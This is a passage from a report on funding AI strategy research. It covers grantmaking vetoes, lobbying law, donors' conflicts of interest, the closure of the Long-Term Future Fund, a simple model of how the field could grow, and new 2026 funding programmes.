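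These checks weaken the feature of the S-process that helps strategy work most. In the example with Ann and Ben, the strategy group needs only Ann's support. If an organiser can stop a grant because outsiders object, the group also has to avoid alarming anyone influential. A dry paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power would probably pass these checks, but a popular version of the same argument might not.

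### Law and political caution

American tax law restricts lobbying more strictly for private foundations than for ordinary charities. A private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a 20% tax on the amount, with heavier penalties if it doesn't correct the mistake. An ordinary charity can do some lobbying. If it chooses a limit based on its spending, it can spend up to a fifth of its budget on lobbying if it is small, and up to $1 million a year if it is among the largest. Foundations can give general support to charities that lobby, provided they don't earmark the money for lobbying.

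Another kind of non-profit, known as a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, can lobby without a fixed limit, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. Some groups therefore set up two organisations. SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety in 2025 and $772,000 for its separate Action Fund, which works on policy.

These rules should have little direct effect on strategy research. Lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation, and the law exempts non-partisan research that sets out the evidence fully and fairly, even if it reaches a conclusion. Studying whether slowing AI development would make people safer need not involve lobbying. If anything, the law gives foundations a reason to fund research instead of campaigns.

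Foundations also have political and reputational reasons to avoid some policy work. In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy and that Good Ventures did pay for plenty of work involving Republicans. His team recommended projects it couldn't support to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and he thought good conservative projects were scarcer than the money to fund them.

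One critic replied that the other donors rejected most of these recommendations, so a project that Good Ventures wouldn't support often got nothing. Muehlhauser agreed that the donors declined most of his recommendations, but said that together they often ended up funding the groups he had in mind. He and the critic also disagreed about whether he knew the people who could start good conservative projects. If such people expected a refusal and never applied, he would find few projects however much money was available.

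Political caution mostly affects advocates. Muehlhauser said that most of the team's AI funding had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, and gave Epoch as an example. Strategy research fits that preference well. Political caution would harm it indirectly if researchers avoided questions whose answers might embarrass a donor, but nothing in the exchange shows that this has happened.

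SFF has had trouble with the same boundary. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund introduced confusing eligibility rules in 2026, partly to avoid spending a large share of its money on "advocacy". Yet Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which require persuading governments. A strategy group that explains its findings to officials could reasonably wonder whether it counts as an advocate.

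### Funders with ties to AI companies

A donor's financial interests may matter more to strategy researchers than to technical ones, whose results often help AI companies. If a strategy study recommended stopping the largest training runs and governments agreed, a donor with shares in an AI company could lose money because of research it had paid for.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. AI safety groups can't apply to the foundation for funding. Because it hasn't named its resilience grants, outsiders can't tell whether it would support research that recommended limits on OpenAI. Its money could still be very useful for work that doesn't threaten the company, such as defences against biological attacks.

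Coefficient and Good Ventures try to remove the financial motive by giving away their shares in AI companies, by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, Coefficient plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027, so the shares could be worth a lot. Coefficient still has a weaker interest in the companies' success, because that success would make a charity it supports richer. The rule also doesn't cover non-financial ties, such as Muehlhauser's unpaid seat on Anthropic's board in 2023.

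Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and no single donor dominates its budget. This makes it well placed to fund research that might anger an AI company, and it is considering work on the oversight of such companies. But much of the new money funders are expecting will come from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Astralis's own rule prevents it from accepting that money. If the new donors give as much as people hope, Astralis's share of the field's funding will shrink.

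This report documents no case of a funder rejecting strategy research to protect its investments. Still, a strategy group that studies limits on AI companies has a reason to seek money from several funders with different ties to those companies, and its small staff must write another application for each extra funder.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Independent strategy researchers depend most on small grants. The best-known source of these, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026, after its grantmaking had already shrunk. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5 million to $6 million. Its public database shows only 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, and 13 worth $0.69 million in 2026. The database is incomplete, since another of the fund's records shows $1.52 million for 2026, but that is still far below the earlier level.

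The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for several months. Large funders rarely find it practical to investigate grants this small.

A departing manager explained the decision to close the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had begun making many small grants, and the managers had found other work that seemed more valuable. The fund also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed it. The hardest grants included those to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy. Over time, the charity's ability to handle such grants had begun to influence which ones the manager would consider.

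Many independent strategy researchers fit the first and last items on that list. For example, someone with no employer who studies how governments should prepare for very capable AI needs an individual grant for work close to policy. The manager said these were among the grants they had been most excited about, so a lack of enthusiasm wasn't the obstacle. This is the clearest evidence that grantmaking procedures made it harder to fund a kind of applicant common in strategy research, though the post doesn't include the number of strategy projects the fund turned away.

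The manager also doubted that the main problem was a shortage of hours for evaluating grants, although Coefficient's account of its own limits might suggest it was. The manager thought the field more urgently needed people who notice important ideas that others have missed. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing the work they fund, so they may lack the confidence to back an unpopular idea. The fund had therefore relied mostly on part-time managers who also did research or ran organisations. If the manager is right, Coefficient could hire many more grantmakers and still overlook an unusual strategy project.

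About $2.8 million of the fund's last $3.7 million will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a version of the S-process in which people who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Individuals can apply, and no evaluator or funder can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

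Lightcone Commons is promising for independent strategy researchers because they may need only one of its 15 evaluators to like their work. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in any year. It hadn't published the results by 1 November, so it's too early to say how well strategy work did.

The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. It accepts applications at any time and funds governance research, including work on how to govern a world with very capable AI. It started with about $1 million, enough for only 23 grants of the old fund's average size. It also has to persuade donors again. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge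 the new one.

BlueDot Impact has made far more small grants. By November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total, nearly all in 2026. The average is about $7,200, which might pay for a research trip or a month of part-time work. BlueDot's larger career grants, of up to $200,000, are for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A strategy researcher who has worked independently for three years isn't changing careers, but may need another year's salary to finish a project that no institute has hired them to do.

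## What would make strategy research grow

Doubling the number of strategy jobs would mean adding 33 researchers. This would cost about $10 million a year, or roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Filling those jobs well would be harder than funding them, because newcomers learn the work mostly from experienced researchers, who are few and busy.

### A simple model of growth

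This model uses illustrative numbers, not measurements. Suppose the field has 40 researchers, a quarter of them senior enough to supervise others. Each of those 10 supervises two newcomers a year, so 20 people get training. Half of them stay, which adds 10 researchers. If 10% of the original 40 leave, the field loses four people and ends the year with 46, so it has grown by 15%. As a formula:

growth = s × n × r − d

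Here *s* is the share of researchers who are senior, *n* is the number of newcomers per supervisor each year, *r* is the share of newcomers who stay, and *d* is the share of researchers who leave. With the numbers above, growth is 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15.

If each supervisor took five newcomers instead of two, 25 would stay and the field would grow by 52.5%. That looks very ambitious. MATS, the large fellowship programme, has about 1.2 fellows per mentor at a time, so a mentor who took part twice a year would supervise two or three people. Smaller changes also help:

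| Change to the model | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 5% of researchers leave instead of 10% | 20% |
| 12 of the 40 are senior instead of 10 | 20% |
| Three-quarters of newcomers stay instead of half | 27.5% |
| Each supervisor takes three newcomers instead of two | 27.5% |

Real strategy groups seem to have grown more slowly than in the model's starting case. At that case's rate of 15% a year, the field would have grown by half between 2022 and 2025, but strategy in the strict sense grew little, if at all. If 10% of researchers left each year and the total stayed flat, each supervisor added only 0.4 lasting researchers a year, compared with one in the model. The staff lists don't show whether the cause was too few newcomers, too few jobs for them or too many departures.

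Funding can most quickly raise the share of newcomers who stay, since an institute with a new grant can offer a good fellow a job within weeks. Better pay and longer contracts can also reduce departures, though a salary won't keep someone who leaves to gain influence in government. Funding can only partly raise the number of newcomers per supervisor. An institute can hire managers to take over administration, but a supervisor with 20 hours a week for newcomers can give 10 hours each to two people or only four hours each to five.

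The number of senior researchers changes slowest. In the model, a quarter of the field is always senior, which requires juniors to become supervisors as fast as the field grows. If nobody became ready to supervise for five years and 10% of supervisors left each year, growth would fall from 15% in the first year to about 2% in the fifth, and the field would reach 56 people instead of 80. With five newcomers per supervisor it would reach 106 people, but only six of them would be senior. This scenario is too pessimistic, because some of the 30 juniors would surely be ready sooner.

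Extra money can also raise spending without adding people to the field, as happened when safety researchers left charities for AI companies in 2016. If strategy institutes compete for the same 10 supervisors, they will raise the supervisors' salaries without making the field grow. A new institute may also be unable to spend its grant quickly. Farquhar pointed out on the AI Impacts site that the field's spending would be restrained if new research centres hired slowly.

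### Comparing the main proposals

The costs for individual grants and commissioned answers in this table come from existing programmes. The others are rough illustrations.

| Proposal | Cost | What it changes in the model | When it starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses and posts | $6 million per permanent post | More senior researchers | After several years |
| Three-year grants to small institutes | $7.2 million for eight people | More newcomers stay, fewer researchers leave | Within months |
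| Fellowships | $50,000 per fellow | More newcomers per supervisor | Within months |
| Grants to individuals | $10,000 to $150,000 each | More newcomers stay | Within weeks |
| Commissioned answers to narrow questions | $100,000 to $2 million per project | Nothing directly, but outsiders do some of the work | After about a year |
| Experienced people from other fields | $300,000 a year each | More senior researchers | After a year or two |
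| AI research assistants | $12,000 a year per researcher | Nothing directly, but each researcher does more | Immediately |

Farquhar suggested the university course in 2017. A doctoral programme that opened in 2027 would produce its first graduates around 2031, which is too late if transformative AI arrives within a few years. If transformative AI takes decades, a doctoral programme may be the best option on the list, because students would get years of supervision instead of the months that fellows get. AI strategy has no standard degree, so there are no graduates whose careers would show whether the idea works.

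A $6 million endowment pays for a post that costs $240,000 a year, if the university spends 4% of it annually. A donor would also need protection against the kind of hiring freeze that ended the Future of Humanity Institute. The gift agreement could give the new centre control over its own hiring, though a university might refuse this.

Fellowships are already growing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people but not enough organisations to employ them. In the model, if supervisors take 30 newcomers instead of 20 but institutes still have only 10 openings, the share who stay drops from a half to a third and the field grows no faster. GovAI puts the share of former fellows in longer-term governance jobs at about 60%, which is encouraging, but few of those jobs are in strategy.

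Longer grants would help institutes create more job openings. Coefficient Giving already makes two- and three-year grants to technical and data groups it trusts, and a strategy institute with the same security could offer its best fellows permanent jobs. The most relevant precedent is CSET's five-year grant, but CSET also studied subjects that officials were keen to learn about, so its success can't be credited to the length of its grant alone. A funder that makes a three-year grant may also have to keep paying for a group that disappoints it in the first year.

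Grants to individuals keep people in the field when no institute has room for them. EA Funds argued that whether a pilot project happens often depends on getting a first $25,000, and that open applications bring in projects a funder would never have thought to request. Open applications should suit strategy research, because someone may need to notice a question before a funder can request work on it.

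Some evidence suggests that small-grant programmes could use more money. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, almost three times as many as received funding. The round covered AI safety generally, so it gives little evidence of how many good strategy proposals are waiting for funding. The effect of small grants is also hard to judge. EA Funds expects most of its own to produce modest results or none, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. A funder would therefore need many grants and several years to tell a good programme from a lucky one.

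### Narrow questions, outside experts and AI assistants

A funder can commission answers from people who don't work on AI strategy full time if it can explain what it wants to know. Astralis Foundation tried this in autumn 2026 with *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, in collaboration with the Swiss funder Macroscopic. It offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make the AI transition safe. These countries supply parts for AI chips and host data centres, and they could act as neutral inspectors of an agreement. Researchers might study how to use those positions to make AI safer or help the two great powers coordinate.

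The call partly solves one of the problems Muehlhauser raised earlier, that funders struggled to define strategy projects for outsiders. A specialist in export law can study what bargaining power the chip supply chain gives a country without deciding how the whole AI transition should go. But Astralis had already decided that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shapes it. Whether that's true is itself a strategic question, and applicants who doubt it may not expect to win a grant. Applications closed on 23 October, so it's too early to judge the results.

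Recruiting experienced lawyers, economists and security scholars is the quickest way to get more senior people. Flynn wanted some of these specialists in 2017. If 10 of them joined the 40 researchers in the model and could supervise straight away, the field would have 50 people and twice as many supervisors. In practice, they would need time to learn about AI and how it could cause a catastrophe.

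Jacob Tsimerman's new institute is trying this on a larger scale in technical safety. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have between 30 and 100 by September, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Its hiring could show whether established academics will change fields in large numbers. Mathematicians can still check each other's proofs after they move, but an economist and a general who disagree about an arms race may have no agreed way to settle the question.

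Some funders, including BlueDot and Halcyon Futures, pay for career changes. Halcyon, which also helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions across AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. That figure doesn't show how many of those people would have moved anyway, or how many went into strategy.

AI systems could increase the field's research capacity without adding researchers. If software costing $1,000 a month per researcher saved each of the 40 researchers a fifth of their working time, the field would gain about eight researchers' worth of hours for $480,000 a year, compared with $2.4 million for eight new staff. Forethought has argued for much more investment in AI tools that improve reasoning and coordination, though more for society as a whole than for strategy researchers.

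How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work it does well. Forecasting is promising because people can score a forecast once the date arrives. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, collected comments on open questions from about five people for a strategy meeting, and one person claimed that AI systems already forecast better than humans. An argument about who should control very capable AI can't be scored this way. A researcher has to read it closely to find its mistakes, and checking many plausible AI-written arguments could take up the time AI was supposed to save. Newcomers also learn by summarising the literature and checking facts, so if AI takes over those tasks, supervisors will have to find other ways to train them.

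### Programmes that began in 2026

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September, is the largest new source of money for founders. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation over 18 to 36 months, and more for exceptional cases. An eight-person strategy institute would cost $7.2 million over three years, well within the middle range, so one grant could create another group the size of Forethought.

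It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving wants such an application. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to create "research, technologies, and institutions" to help humanity handle transformative AI, which could easily include strategy. But its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a mostly technical founder, with experience in machine learning, security or complex hardware. It also welcomes good communicators and people who have built organisations. Astral Codex Ten described Tailwind as being for technical safety and "the surrounding infrastructure".

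Founders may also pitch ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list, but Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that don't aim directly at catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to study how a small faction could seize power with AI should pass this filter, but one to study how to share the wealth from AI might not, even though that is also part of handling the transition well.

BlueDot's grants are faster and much smaller. Its Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 take five days on average, and its Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project. BlueDot describes their scope as AI safety and biosecurity and doesn't mention strategy. It has also published a list of projects it would like someone to start. As of November, all 10 were about biosecurity, with AI projects to follow.

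The Transformative AI Fund most clearly invites strategy researchers to apply. Its announcement names "post-AGI governance", or how to govern a world that already has AI about as capable as people. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also lists policy analysis and forecasting among the work the fund supports. But the fund is small, and its starting money would pay only about three researchers at an institute for a year. It hadn't announced any grants by 1 November, and its first report is due by the end of the year.

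The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme that started in September, also covers strategy subjects, including the concentration of power, international agreements and AI's gradual effects on people. It takes applicants at any career stage, so a student or an experienced historian could apply.

Claire Zabel's team at Coefficient Giving began in 2025 and is already doing strategy research on what to do if transformative AI arrives soon. Projects that would matter most in that case are now one of four kinds of work listed in Coefficient's *Navigating Transformative AI*, alongside technical research, governance and capacity-building. The team can act on its conclusions quickly because it works inside the largest funder. But if it keeps them private, outside researchers can't correct them. The team may also compete with small institutes for the same few people.

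Caleb Watney's new policy team at Coefficient is closer to governance than to strategy. Watney writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that he wants the team's ideas to have support in both American parties, because nobody knows who will be in power when a chance to change policy comes. Strategy researchers could help decide which ideas are worth building that support for.

These programmes leave a gap in funding for existing strategy groups. Tailwind, BlueDot's Seed Grants and the Transformative AI Fund all favour new projects, and Coefficient's open call for governance research closed in January 2026. A small institute that has worked on the same question for years now needs a large funder to seek it out, or has to apply to a shared process such as Lightcone Commons.

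New institutes also need grantmakers' time, which is scarce. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that looking for founders takes Coefficient's staff much longer than handling renewals and applications. A funder could therefore like the idea of a new strategy institute and still not have time to find someone to lead it.

### Funding organisations before the donations arrive

Many funders expect a wave of donations from shareholders in AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, reasoned that a dollar given now is worth more if charities will receive a lot of money next year. Coefficient agrees, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

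In the growth model, a field of 40 researchers that starts growing at 15% a year today has 53 in two years. If it waits for the new donors, it still has 40 when they arrive. The donors can raise those researchers' pay, but they can't hire the other 13, who were never trained. At $300,000 per researcher, the larger field could use about $16 million a year and the smaller one $12 million.

EA Funds relayed a warning from Nan Ransohoff, who estimated the size of the wave, that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether there are enough organisations in time. Coefficient has made a similar bet in global health, raising its 2026 support for GiveWell-recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. It did so partly because it expects other donors to continue the work, though it admits that their money is far from guaranteed.

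The bet could fail if AI companies lose much of their value. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the new money to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so the field's existing donors could have less to give at the same time as the new donors fail to appear.

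Strategy research is small enough for a funder to insure against a crash. If a funder promised to pay the 13 extra researchers for two years after a crash, it would risk $7.8 million. The researchers would still be useful, because slower AI progress would give them more time to answer questions before anyone had to act on the answers. Supporting a technical laboratory that had tripled its staff and computing budget would cost much more.

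### The case for keeping strategy research small

Strategy research may need only a few very able people. The 2013 race model was eight pages long and gave many others something to work on. Forethought, which listed eight staff in 2025, says its research was one of the main influences on how the careers charity 80,000 Hours now ranks the world's problems. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power second. If a handful of researchers can change what thousands of readers think about working on, tripling the number of researchers might add little.

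However, influence on a sympathetic charity doesn't show that the research is right. In a field of 33 people, only two or three may know a question well enough to find a serious mistake in a paper about it. Flynn also thought that nobody could recognise the ablest people before they had done the work. That is a reason to let more people try, even for someone who wants a small elite. If one newcomer in 20 has the talent, a field that trains 20 people a year finds one, and a field that trains 50 finds two or three.

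Growth can also lower quality. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that too much money can damage a field if only a few groups can use it. He is writing about political advocacy in Washington, where visible spending provokes opponents, which a paper on macrostrategy is unlikely to do. But strategy research could also suffer from relying on too few groups. If one institute trained most newcomers, they might learn its assumptions along with its methods. Funders can reduce this risk by supporting several institutes that disagree, and by limiting growth to what the number of good supervisors allows. In the model, that means accepting growth closer to 15% than 52.5%.

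Perhaps the strategy work that matters is now done inside AI companies and governments. They make the decisions, and they know things outsiders don't, such as how far ahead a company is and how much of its research AI already does. An outside institute may spend a year on a question that a company's staff could answer in an afternoon. This objection to outside research is much stronger than it was in 2017, when few governments had anyone working on advanced AI.

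An AI company has little reason to publish a study concluding that someone should slow it down, and a government may not want to examine how its own officials could misuse AI. Those questions need researchers who work for neither. Companies and governments also hire from the same small pool, so even if they are doing the important work, training more strategy researchers would help them do it better. Some people would leave strategy to future AI systems, but Forethought's *Our research* argues that rapid progress would force a quick succession of decisions that are hard to reverse, and that society can't always hand these over to AI.

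The hardest objection to answer is that strategy research may be worse value for money than technical research. Technical research produces methods that other laboratories can test and companies can use, but after years of strategy research, experts still disagree about whether slower AI progress is safer. A donor with another $10 million could reasonably prefer to fund the technical work.

The best argument for funding strategy research is that it can improve how the rest of the money for AI safety is spent. Suppose a donor has $1 billion for AI safety and moves $10 million of it from average technical projects to strategy. The move pays off if the research makes the other $990 million just over 1% more useful. A 10% chance of making it 10% more useful would almost break even. Muehlhauser, who spent years on this kind of research, wasn't sure in 2021 that it had made the strategy much clearer.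 A donor who expects similar results from the next few years of strategy research should fund the technical work instead.
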